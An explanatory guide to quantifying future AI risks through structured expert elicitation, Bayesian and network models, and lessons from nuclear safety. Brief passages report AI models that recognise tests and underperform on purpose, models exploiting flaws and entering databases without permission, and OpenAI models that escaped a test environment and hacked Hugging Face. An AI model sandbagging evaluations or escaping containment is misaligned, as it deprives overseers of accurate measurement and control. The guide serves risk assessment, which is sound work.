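# Estimating future AI risks with structured expert judgement, Bayesian hierarchical models and triangulation

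## What a forward-looking AI risk estimate is made from

A risk estimate is a probability, or a distribution over amounts of harm, for a defined event in a defined future period. Insurers and engineers routinely produce such estimates, mostly from long records of similar events such as house fires or pump failures. No such record exists for harms from artificial intelligence that have not yet happened, so analysts have to estimate their risk from indirect evidence. They obtain numerical judgements from experts by a fixed, recorded procedure (structured elicitation) and use a Bayesian hierarchical model to combine many uncertain estimates while allowing for real differences between them. They also compare lines of evidence whose likely errors differ (triangulation).

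The underlying notion of risk comes from safety engineering, where Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick in 1981 described a risk as a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to AI and adds that risk analysis needs both scenarios, to show how the harm comes about, and likelihoods, to guide trade-offs. In this usage, a risk model is an explicit structure for computing a risk estimate from component quantities.

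### Why past frequency is not enough

To estimate how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2030, we need to define a catastrophe. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) offers a usable definition: a single incident in which a frontier model (one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or evading its developer's control.

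Suppose an analyst looks back over four years and finds no catastrophes. If catastrophes occur at a constant average rate of λ per year, the chance of four years without one is e^(−4λ), which falls below 5% only when λ exceeds 0.75. So at the conventional 95% level, the record rules out only rates higher than one catastrophe every sixteen months. A rate of one every ten years, which most people would find alarming, would still produce four years without a catastrophe about two-thirds of the time.

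Waiting for more data is of limited help because the rate keeps changing. Models in 2026 can do things that models in 2022 could not, more people use them, and defenders change their habits too. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) notes that within a single year some hypothetical risks became documented ones, as models found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. An analyst can get a longer record by widening the comparison to, say, all cyberattacks or all new technologies. But then someone has to judge how much AI resembles the rest of the class, because the count doesn't show this.

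Stated probabilities vary widely because so little constrains them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives experts' estimates of the risk of a catastrophe involving AI, which are 0.3% for the years to 2030 and 2% for the years to 2050. It also cites a 25% estimate from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for human extinction within a few decades. These estimates cover different events and periods, so the gap between them is not a clean measure of disagreement, but it is odd that the more extreme event has the higher probability.

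### Experiments, incident records and expert judgement

Researchers can run experiments and benchmarks before any harm occurs. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks on which researchers score a model; an uplift experiment compares people who attempt a task with AI and people who attempt it without. Both are repeatable, and both test the system in question instead of its predecessors. Their main weakness is that the test is far removed from the harm. Touzet and colleagues treat a capability score as an input to the risk model, never its output, because the score leaves out who would attack, which target they would choose and what would stop them. The second international AI safety report, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), calls this an "evaluation gap". Another weakness is that some models can tell a test from real use and change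 their behaviour accordingly, according to the release announcing the International AI Safety Report (2026).

Incident records have the opposite merits. They describe events in the world, shaped by real attackers, defenders and luck, so nobody has to guess how a laboratory result would carry over. But the records are incomplete, and the gaps are not random. In July 2026 OpenAI models under internal test escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that California's law did not require OpenAI to disclose the event, and that the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to reveal it. Most of the statute's categories of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, so they can exclude near misses, which a forward-looking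 estimate needs most. The reports that developers do file are exempt from the state's public records act, so an outside analyst's count of published incidents depends partly on what companies decided to publish.

Expert judgement is the only one of these sources that can bear directly on an event nobody has seen. A specialist in network defence can weigh a benchmark result against years of seeing intrusions fail for mundane reasons, and estimate the outcome numerically. But nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes, so confidence and seniority are poor guides to accuracy. Experts also read the same papers and talk to one another, so they may all make the same mistake, and their agreement will then look like confirmation. Elicitation protocols reduce some of these errors but cannot supply knowledge the experts lack.

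### Probability as a degree of belief

"The probability of a catastrophe by 2030 is 2%" expresses a degree of belief: how strongly someone with particular evidence should expect the event, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). It is not a frequency, because the years to 2030 happen only once. Two people with different evidence may hold different degrees of belief, but these are not arbitrary, because the rules of probability determine how each must change when new evidence comes in.

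The belief before the evidence is the prior. The likelihood is the probability of seeing that evidence if a given hypothesis were true, and the belief afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them, for a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not H) P(not H)]

Suppose an analyst gives a prior of 10% to the hypothesis that a new model can carry out a certain stage of a network intrusion unaided. An evaluation team then tests the model on a simulated network. A model with the ability would pass with probability 80%. A model that lacks the ability in real networks would still pass with probability 20%, because test networks are simpler. If the model passes, Bayes' rule gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the hypothesis and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 against it. The posterior is therefore 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31%, which is about three times the prior but still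 below one half.

If the model had failed the test, the posterior would have been 0.02 / 0.74, or 2.7%. Suppose the analyst suspects that the model recognises tests and sometimes underperforms on purpose, so that a capable model would fail half the time instead of a fifth of the time. The same failed test then gives a posterior of 0.05 / 0.77, or 6.5%. The analyst's doubt about the quality of the evidence enters the calculation through the likelihood, so a failed test lowers the probability that the model is capable by less.

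Small probabilities are hard to compare on the ordinary scale, where 0.1% and 1% look close together although one is ten times the other. Analysts therefore often work in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). An even chance has log-odds of 0, 10% has −2.20, 1% has −4.60 and 0.1% has −6.91, so each tenfold drop lowers the log-odds by roughly the same amount. Log-odds also turn updating into addition. The 10% prior has log-odds of −2.20. The passed test is four times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, so it adds ln 4 = 1.39. The sum is −0.81, which converts back to 31%.

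### Calibration and the Brier score

The outcome of a single event cannot show whether a degree of belief about it was right or wrong, unless that belief was 0 or 1, but a forecaster's stated probabilities can be assessed over many events. Calibration is the agreement between those probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10%, about one in ten occurs. For quantities, forecasters give intervals, and nine in ten of their 90% intervals should contain the true value.

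A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A scoring rule rewards both honesty about uncertainty and the ability to tell one case from another. The most common is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better. Someone who gives 20%, 70% and 5% to three events, of which only the second happens, scores (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.0025) / 3 = 0.044. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

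The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. Someone who believes q and states p expects a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so shading the number up to sound prudent or down to sound calm worsens the expected score.

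The score is little help in comparing experts' forecasts of rare catastrophes. Suppose one expert gives a 0.3% chance of a catastrophe by 2030, another gives 2%, and none occurs. They score 0.000009 and 0.0004. Both scores are nearly perfect, so they don't show which expert to trust, even though the second estimate is almost seven times the first. Analysts therefore test experts on seed questions, whose answers the analysts know or will soon know, but they must then argue that skill on those questions carries over to forecasting catastrophes.

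### Ignorance and chance

An outcome can be uncertain for two reasons. Risk analysts use the term epistemic uncertainty for ignorance of a quantity that has a definite value, such as the share of attacks of a certain type that would get through today's defences. Research can reduce this ignorance. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance variation, which research cannot remove. Even someone who knew that share exactly could not say whether the next attack will succeed.

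Treating an uncertain probability as if it were known changes the answer. Suppose attackers make 20 independent attempts in a year. If each is known to have a 5% probability of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Now suppose the analyst thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. The average is still 5%, but the chance of at least one success is 18% in the first case and 85% in the second, which averages to 52%. The analyst can also report that the chance is either 18% or 85% and that finding out which would be worth some money, which is more useful than reporting 52%.

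Touzet and colleagues regard the uncertainty about advanced AI as largely epistemic. They point to the lack of historical data, outsiders' lack of access to the models, and the fact that a model's inner workings are the result of training rather than an engineer's design.

### How nuclear safety came to quantify unseen accidents

Nuclear engineers have faced the same difficulty. Until the mid-1960s, American regulators argued that the physical barriers around a reactor would hold in even the worst accident, so its probability did not matter. In 1966, experts recognised that a melting core in a large reactor could breach those barriers. Safety then depended on such an accident being improbable enough, but no reactor had enough operating history to demonstrate this.

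The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) estimated the frequency of reactor accidents by breaking them into steps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, and branches forward at each safety system that may work or fail. A fault tree works backwards from a failure to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could produce it. As an illustration, suppose pipes break once in a thousand reactor-years, cooling then fails one time in a hundred, and the containment fails one time in ten after that. The whole sequence would then occur once in a million reactor-years. This method can estimate the frequency of a sequence nobody has seen, provided there is evidence on each step and the steps do not share a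 hidden cause.

WASH-1400 put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, and critics attacked it at once. A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis found the method sound but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. It began with small faults and operator errors, the kind of sequence that WASH-1400 had ranked above the large pipe breaks on which regulators had concentrated. The study was therefore right about an important source of danger but too precise about the size of the risk, and the same may be true of AI risk estimates.

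The commission's next major attempt, NUREG-1150, covered five American plants and was published in final form in 1990. Its analysts convened large panels of experts for questions that neither experiments nor computer simulations could settle, such as the pressure at which a containment would fail. Reviewers had criticised how the 1987 draft handled expert opinion, and for the revision the panels were trained in probability, wrote down their reasons and gave full distributions instead of single values. Quantified risk later became part of ordinary regulation, with a benchmark of less than one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years.

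How far the nuclear precedent applies to AI is debatable. Jackson and colleagues object that the nuclear method assumes engineers can list the ways a system fails in advance, which works for a reactor but poorly for a general-purpose model used in open-ended settings. WASH-1400 could also base many of its links on failure records for pumps and valves. Few links in an AI scenario have comparable data, so much more of the estimate comes from the expert panels.

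### Who now asks for estimates

The most explicit demand comes from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code is voluntary, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the European Commission and the AI Board have confirmed it as an adequate way to meet duties under the AI Act. Under Measure 3.3 of the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (text current in August 2026), companies that sign the Code commit to model each systemic risk with "at least state-of-the-art" methods, starting from written scenarios. Under Measure 3.4, they estimate the probability and severity of harm. Other measures call for model evaluations and list incident data and expert panels among the ways to gather information, so the estimates can draw on all three kinds of evidence. Companies must also estimate when they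 will have a model that passes the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and their safety margins must allow for uncertainties such as the past accuracy of similar assessments.

Measure 3.4 allows estimates to be qualitative, and the examples given include a bare "moderate" or "critical". Jackson and colleagues add that the Code does not define "state of the art" and that specialists have reached no consensus on what it would be. A definition may emerge from practice. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that signatories and the Commission have discussed how to forecast when models will reach higher capability levels and how to combine companies' estimates into an industry-wide view. The Commission has also had enforcement powers over these models since 2 August 2026, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of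 EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) dates its first formal requests for information to 29 August.

California's SB 53 requires frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using these models internally, by default every three months. The law defines catastrophic risk by numbers of casualties and dollars, but these disclosures need not include a numerical probability. Ziosi describes the law's purpose as generating evidence for later policy and notes that New York and Illinois have taken up similar frameworks. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that California published recommendations for further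 legislation on 18 November 2026, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers.

A company or regulator that wants a numerical estimate of an AI risk first defines the harm and divides it into quantities that people can estimate. It then questions experts, tests their calibration and combines their answers. A hierarchical model links the combined answers to data. Comparing different kinds of evidence, different risk models and the forecasts of AI systems helps to expose errors that an analyst would miss by using only one of them. The company or regulator can judge whether the estimate is good enough for its decision only after these steps.

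## Defining the harm and dividing it into quantities that can be estimated

### Specifying the target

Before asking forecasters for estimates, the analyst has to define the harm precisely enough that independent judges could later agree on whether it had happened. Otherwise, forecasters may estimate different events, and their answers can't be compared. The definition has to specify the event, its minimum severity, the time period, what counts as caused by AI, and what forecasters should assume about policy and AI capability.

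*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) defines the most extreme harm, human extinction caused by AI. It counts extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000 at any time before 2100, so forecasters need not argue about whether a few survivors would rule it out. AI must be a proximate cause, which covers deaths that would have been extremely unlikely "but for" substantial AI involvement in the preceding year.

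The test in California's SB 53 is only whether a model "materially contributes" to the harm. The two tests can give very different counts when the harm also occurs without AI. Suppose criminals would carry out 100 successful attacks a year without AI and 150 with it, and that they use AI in 120 of the 150. AI may then contribute to 120 attacks, but it adds only 50. Those 50 are the uplift, meaning the change in risk caused by access to AI. A company deciding whether to release a model mainly needs to know the uplift, while an insurer who pays for all 150 attacks needs to know the total.

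The measure of severity matters too. A certain loss of $100 million and a 1% chance of losing $10 billion have the same expected value, but only the second can exceed the billion-dollar threshold in California's definition. The time period matters because probabilities accumulate, so a constant 1% chance per year becomes a 9.6% chance over ten years.

Forecasters also need to know which conditions to assume. Suppose a billion-dollar attack has a 10% chance of happening if criminals get unrestricted use of a much more capable model, and a 2% chance if they don't. A forecaster who thinks such access is 40% likely should answer 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2% = 5.2%. Another who reads the question as assuming access should answer 10%, and neither has made a mistake. The analyst can avoid the confusion by asking separately for the probability of access and the probability of an attack with and without it,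 and can then revise one of these if a new law or model changes it.

AI companies' danger thresholds are mostly too vague to serve as targets for estimation. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the cyber thresholds in companies' safety frameworks and finds that many depend on capability alone and have little connection to evidence. Microsoft's, for example, refers to "meaningful uplift" for attackers of low to medium skill, and nobody can estimate the probability of that until someone specifies how much uplift is meaningful. The AI developer Magic is more exact. One of its criteria is a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws, though this still describes capability rather than harm.

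### Conditional trees

Forecasters have little evidence about an outcome as remote as extinction by 2100, so McCaslin and colleagues looked for nearer events that would change their estimates. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters, generalist forecasters with a record of high accuracy on short-run questions. In an hour, each interviewee estimated the probability of extinction, then suggested events that were at least 10% likely by an early date such as 2030 and would raise that estimate a lot. The interviewee chose the best event and gave a new estimate assuming it happened. They then repeated the exercise for later dates to produce a conditional tree, a branching diagram that links near events to the final outcome by conditional probabilities.

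The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with definite answers. One suggestion was that AI systems might shut people out of ordinary civic life. This became the question of whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will have done any of several specific things, such as preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

To rank such questions, McCaslin and colleagues measured how far each answer would be expected to move a forecaster. Write U for the final outcome, C for the intermediate event and p for the current probability of U. The value of information is

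VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U | C), p) + P(not C) × KL(P(U | not C), p)

where KL(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p)) measures the distance from the old probability p to the new one q. Dividing by the largest value possible, −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p), gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average.

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 2%, thinks an event is 20% likely, and would move to 6% if it happened. The rules of probability then require a move to 1% if it did not, since 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1% = 2%. Learning whether the event happened would remove 8% of the forecaster's uncertainty about extinction. A more dramatic event, which would raise the estimate to 50% but has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, would remove 1.3%. The interviewers noticed that people tended to propose dramatic, improbable events, and this calculation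 corrects for that tendency.

Eight superforecasters rated a shortlist of the questions alongside popular ones from forecasting websites. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. Answering the highest-rated question overall, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments responding ineffectually, would remove only 6.3% of the raters' uncertainty, compared with 0.28% for the best question from the websites. The ratings measure how far eight people expect to change their minds, not how well an event predicts extinction, and one strong opinion could raise a question's average.

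An event in a conditional tree does not have to cause the final outcome. It may only be evidence that the outcome is more likely, as a fever is evidence of an infection. Conditional trees therefore help analysts decide which events to monitor. To calculate how much harm to expect, or which defence would prevent the most harm, analysts need a risk model built from the steps that produce the harm.

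### SaferAI's risk equation

The research organisation SaferAI published a method for building such models in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps: choose scenarios, divide each into quantities, estimate the risk without AI, choose measurements of AI capability, estimate how AI changes each quantity, and combine the results. For misuse by people, the central equation is

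expected annual damage = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Suppose 200 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, 3% of attempts succeed, and a success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is $30 million a year. Now suppose AI raises the number of groups to 240, the attempts per group to 12, the success rate to 4% and the cost of a success to $550,000. None of the four quantities has risen by more than a third, but the expected damage has more than doubled, to about $63 million a year. A test that measured only the success rate would have missed most of the increase.

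The team applied the method to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). They sorted attacks by type of attacker, type of target and method of attack. Such a classification can produce hundreds of combinations (560 in the methodology's example), so they kept nine. They favoured attacks that were already common and in which they expected AI to help, and dropped unrealistic combinations and near-duplicates. The nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For the stages of an attack, they used MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 attacker objectives, and included an objective only if failing at it would stop the attack.

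Next the team estimated each quantity for a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help, using historical rates, case studies and a specialist's review. They tested the review by replacing three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario with false ones. The reviewer objected to all three. In one case the team had raised a best guess from 50% to 85%, and the reviewer suggested 60%. This is mildly reassuring, but the test involved only one reviewer, and the team had warned them that some of the values might be false.

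The risk model accounts for AI through risk indicators, which are measurements of an AI system that serve as indirect evidence about a quantity in the model. Murray and colleagues used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software vulnerabilities. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked about five from each benchmark. For each task, they asked what value a quantity would take if attackers had an AI system that could reliably solve that task but nothing harder. A panel of nine security experts answered for one scenario, and AI systems playing the part of experts answered for the other eight.

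The answers form a curve relating benchmark score to risk, so an analyst can look up a new model's estimated risk as soon as someone has tested it. But the curve depends on what the benchmarks measure, and neither one tests social engineering (manipulating people), which several of the scenarios depend on. The estimators had to guess how much a system that solves security puzzles would help with social engineering.

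### Gates, distributions and sampling

A gate is a rule for combining the probabilities of smaller steps into the probability of a larger one. At an AND gate every step must succeed, so the probabilities multiply: two steps at 50% and 40% give 20%. At an OR gate any one route is enough and the attacker can try them all. The chance of success is then one minus the chance that every route fails:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

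If an attacker tries two independent routes, one with a 30% chance of success and the other with 20%, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%. Murray and colleagues add a CHOICE gate for cases where taking one route rules out the others. With this gate, if half the attackers take each route, the chance of success is the average, 25%.

If two routes share a step, treating them as independent overstates the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose both begin with the same step, which succeeds half the time, and each then has a 40% chance of succeeding. Each route alone has a 20% chance, and combining those totals with an OR gate that assumes independence gives 36%. But both routes fail if the shared step fails, so the correct figure is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 32%.

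Experts are unsure of each input, so Murray and colleagues ask them for a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. They then fit a curve to these answers. For probabilities they use the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves confined to the range from 0 to 1. For example, a Beta distribution with parameters 3 and 9 closely matches a best guess of 20% with a 90% interval from 8% to 47%. Its mean is 25%, higher than the best guess, because the interval extends further above the best guess than below it.

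A quantity such as the number of attackers can be modelled with the PERT distribution, a rescaled Beta distribution with a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b. Its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6. With a minimum of 50 attackers, a most likely value of 100 and a maximum of 450, the mean is 150, which is 50% above the most likely value. Multiplying the most likely values of several quantities can therefore badly understate the expected damage.

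Monte Carlo sampling combines these distributions into an estimate of the damage. A computer draws a random value for each quantity, calculates the damage, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is. Murray and colleagues take all the values in each draw from a single expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about everything produces consistently pessimistic draws. Mixing one expert's high numbers with another's low ones would make the overall uncertainty look too small.

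The resulting spread covers only uncertainty about damage in an average year, not chance variation between years. To find the probability that next year's damage exceeds a billion dollars, an analyst would have to add a second layer of sampling for that variation, which Murray and colleagues left out to keep the method simple.

### What the nine cyber models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. The estimates were higher still when Murray and colleagues assumed an AI system that could reliably solve all the benchmark tasks they used. The October 2025 systems increased the estimated risk most for phishing by amateurs. The estimates showed no general pattern of AI helping weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. None of the four quantities in the equation accounted for most of the increase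 across scenarios, and the number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor.

The estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which is possible. But the method of calculation also contributed, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical intervals than those in the estimates without AI. For example, suppose the PERT distribution above, which has a mean of 150, is replaced by one that runs from 80 to 120 around the same best guess of 100. The mean drops to 100, and the estimated risk falls by a third.

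Murray and colleagues present their figures as illustrations of what such models can provide and recommend against using the exact values for decisions. They think the results may still help with comparisons, such as deciding which risks deserve attention first. The models assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's dangerous abilities and that defenders do not respond, which raises the estimates. The estimates are also lowered because the nine scenarios cover only part of the possible harm and the experts' intervals may miss rare, enormous losses. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the figures can't safely be treated as upper or lower limits. The figures also apply to AI systems that are now more than a year old.

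### Dependence between steps

The most serious error in multiplying the probabilities of steps is treating the steps as independent when they are not. Suppose an attack has five steps and attackers succeed at each one 60% of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.6^5, or about 7.8%.

Now suppose half the attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 30% of the time. The average success rate for each step is still 60%. But the skilled half complete all five steps with probability 0.9^5, or 59%, and the unskilled half with probability 0.3^5, or 0.2%. The average probability of completing all five steps is therefore 29.6%, almost four times the first answer. An analyst who had only separate data on each step could not tell the two cases apart.

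The multiplication itself is sound if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded:

P(all steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

In the example, three-quarters of the attackers who pass the first step are skilled, so the chance of passing the second is 75%, not 60%. The remaining steps have probabilities of 84%, 88% and 89%, and the product of all five is 29.6%. Murray and colleagues ask for conditional probabilities of this kind, but these are difficult to give because an expert has to remember that attackers who reach the fifth step are not typical. An expert who pictures the same average attacker throughout will answer 60% for every step.

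Dependence has the opposite effect at an OR gate. If two independent routes each have a 60% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 84%. If the same mixture of skilled and unskilled attackers tries both, the chance is only 75%, because those who fail at one route tend to fail at the other. Assuming independence therefore understates the risk from long chains and overstates the risk from backup routes. Similarly, several safeguards with a common weakness protect less than they would if they failed independently.

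The quantities in the risk equation can also depend on one another. More criminals will attempt an attack that has become easier, but the SaferAI models do not include this link. Suppose 100 attempts with a 2% success rate and 300 attempts with a 6% success rate are equally likely. Multiplying the averages gives 200 × 4% = 8 successes, but the expected number is (2 + 18)/2 = 10.

Ignorance about AI can also link the steps. Jackson and colleagues' workshop paper points out that if an AI system turns out to be better than expected at one step, it will probably be better than expected at the others too, yet most current risk models assume the steps are independent. A flaw in testing would have a similar effect. Murray and colleagues note that if evaluators fail to bring out a model's full abilities, or the model underperforms on purpose, all the risk estimates that use those tests will be too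 low.

An analyst can represent a common cause, such as attacker skill, as a variable that influences several steps. If the common cause is unknown, a statistical tool called a copula can link the quantities instead. Both methods add more numbers to estimate. There are 10 pairs among five quantities and 45 among ten, so modelling every possible link soon becomes impractical. It makes more sense to include the one or two common causes that would change the answer most.

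### Bayesian networks for risk thresholds

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to those it directly influences. Each variable has a table listing the probabilities of its values for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. The probability of any complete outcome is the product of the entries that match it, one from each table. In the five-step example, the network would have one variable for skill, with an arrow to each step.

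An analyst can also use a network to reason backwards, from results to causes. If an attacker passes the first step, the probability that the attacker is skilled rises from 50% to 75%, and the forecasts for the other four steps rise too. The analyst can enter a new test result or incident in the same way and recalculate every probability connected to it.

SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but simple ones designed to calculate the chance that a whole attack succeeds. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that these models can't be used to answer arbitrary questions, such as how success at one step changes the chance of success at another. Jackson and Raman's team uses Bayesian networks to judge whether an AI-enabled threat has crossed a threshold that should trigger a response, such as an audit or a pause in deployment. Their case study is AI-assisted phishing, and they do not propose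 a definitive threshold. The workshop paper, which compares the two approaches, notes that networks like Jackson and Raman's can include defences as variables alongside attackers' abilities. They are therefore better suited to estimating how a new safeguard would change the risk, an effect that SaferAI's nine models mostly leave out.

The extra flexibility requires estimating many more probabilities. A yes-or-no variable with five yes-or-no influences needs 32 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Few of these will come from data, and experts cannot give careful answers to a thousand questions. The arrows also cannot form a loop, so a standard network cannot represent attackers and defenders repeatedly adapting to each other.

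SaferAI's equation is the more practical starting point for a company that wants to know how much damage to expect and which step to defend. A regulator that has to revise one judgement as different kinds of evidence arrive has more reason to build a fuller network, provided it keeps the number of arrows small.

### How finely to divide

Dividing a harm into many quantities helps because narrow questions are easier to answer. A security specialist may know how often attackers get past a certain defence but have no idea how much damage AI-assisted crime will cause next year. The analyst can also use different specialists and benchmarks for each question. When two experts disagree about the total, the analyst can see which step they disagree about and whether research could settle it.

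There are three arguments for asking experts about the whole directly instead of dividing it into steps. First, an expert who estimates whether a capable attacker will get into a network can allow for routes that nobody has written down. A risk model that includes only three routes gives all others a probability of zero unless the analyst adds a term for unlisted causes, which Murray and colleagues omitted for simplicity. Second, experts who estimate each step separately may picture a different attack each time, so their combined answers might not describe any attack that could happen. Third, participants in the workshop warned that a long calculation can look more exact than its inputs justify.

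Whether dividing a question improves the estimate depends largely on whether the errors in the separate answers are independent. If each of five probabilities is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 and the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.5. If the errors all go the same way, the product will be wrong by a factor of 7.6. An expert whose direct guess is usually wrong by a factor of four would therefore do better to divide the question if the errors are independent, and worse if they all go the same way. Experts who share an exaggerated or dismissive view of AI will make errors that go the same way.

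Experiments offer some support for dividing a forecast into parts, but on easier problems than AI risk. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews this work and cites a 1990 study by Edmundson, in which people used a program that led them to identify trends and seasonal patterns before forecasting. Their forecasts were significantly better than unaided judgement and about as good as statistical methods. These forecasters had a long series of past values to work from, which AI risk analysts lack.

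*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) comes closer, because it concerns what an opponent will do. It compares probabilities people gave directly with probabilities calculated from their answers to smaller questions, using four methods of recombining them, on topics from politics, products and sports. Recombining seemed to help more on difficult questions, and it improved the average Brier score of people who knew less about the subject. One of the four methods gave forecasts that were too extreme. These results are encouraging for AI risk, where the questions are difficult and nobody knows much, but none of this work tested rare catastrophes.

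Murray and colleagues stop dividing once an expert can estimate each step and the steps cover the ways AI might help. They also leave a step whole if good data exist for its overall result but not for its parts. An analyst can check the breakdown by asking some experts for the overall probability before they see the steps. If the step estimates multiply to 8% but the direct estimates cluster around 30%, the experts may be allowing for a route that the risk model lacks, or for skilled attackers who succeed at every step. They may also be guessing badly, and the easiest way to find out is to ask them to explain the gap.

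## Running a structured elicitation

Once an analyst has divided a harm into quantities, experts have to estimate many of them. A structured elicitation settles in advance which experts take part, what the questions mean and what evidence everyone sees, and it leaves a record that others can check. If the analyst just emailed a few well-known specialists, the answers would depend on whom the analyst knew, how each specialist read the question and what figures they had seen that week.

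The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is useful to follow step by step because it is cheap, it works by email and SaferAI used it for its cyber risk models. It grew out of the Australian government's requests for help with biosecurity decisions. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes the whole procedure.

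### Choosing the panel

The organisers first divide up the work. A problem owner explains what decision the estimate is for, an analyst designs the questions and processes the answers, and a facilitator runs the discussion. One person can do several of these jobs, but Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, prefer an analyst and facilitator with no stake in the decision. An AI company estimating the risk from its own model would therefore ideally bring in outsiders for both jobs.

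Conflicts of interest on the panel are hard to avoid, since the people who know most about a new AI model often work for its developer. Excluding them would lose knowledge nobody else has. A reasonable compromise is to ask all experts to declare their interests and to recruit people whose interests could bias them in different directions. The organisers can also publish the panel members' names and affiliations, with permission, while identifying each person's answers only by a codename.

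IDEA requires only that panel members be able to understand the questions, and stricter criteria may not produce better estimates. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports a study in which 76 people predicted 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the density of a coral-eating starfish. The researchers could later check 13 of the answers. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, and the best performers were not among the people their colleagues had recommended. Colleagues had also named men as experts more than twice as often as women, although the women's 80% intervals contained the truth 81% of the time and the men's only 61%, partly because the women gave wider intervals.

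Panellists probably need more expertise to judge AI risk, where understanding a question may require knowing both what a benchmark tests and how criminals work. But the reef results are a good reason not to fill a panel with the most famous experts. Varied backgrounds matter more, because people with the same training tend to overlook the same things.

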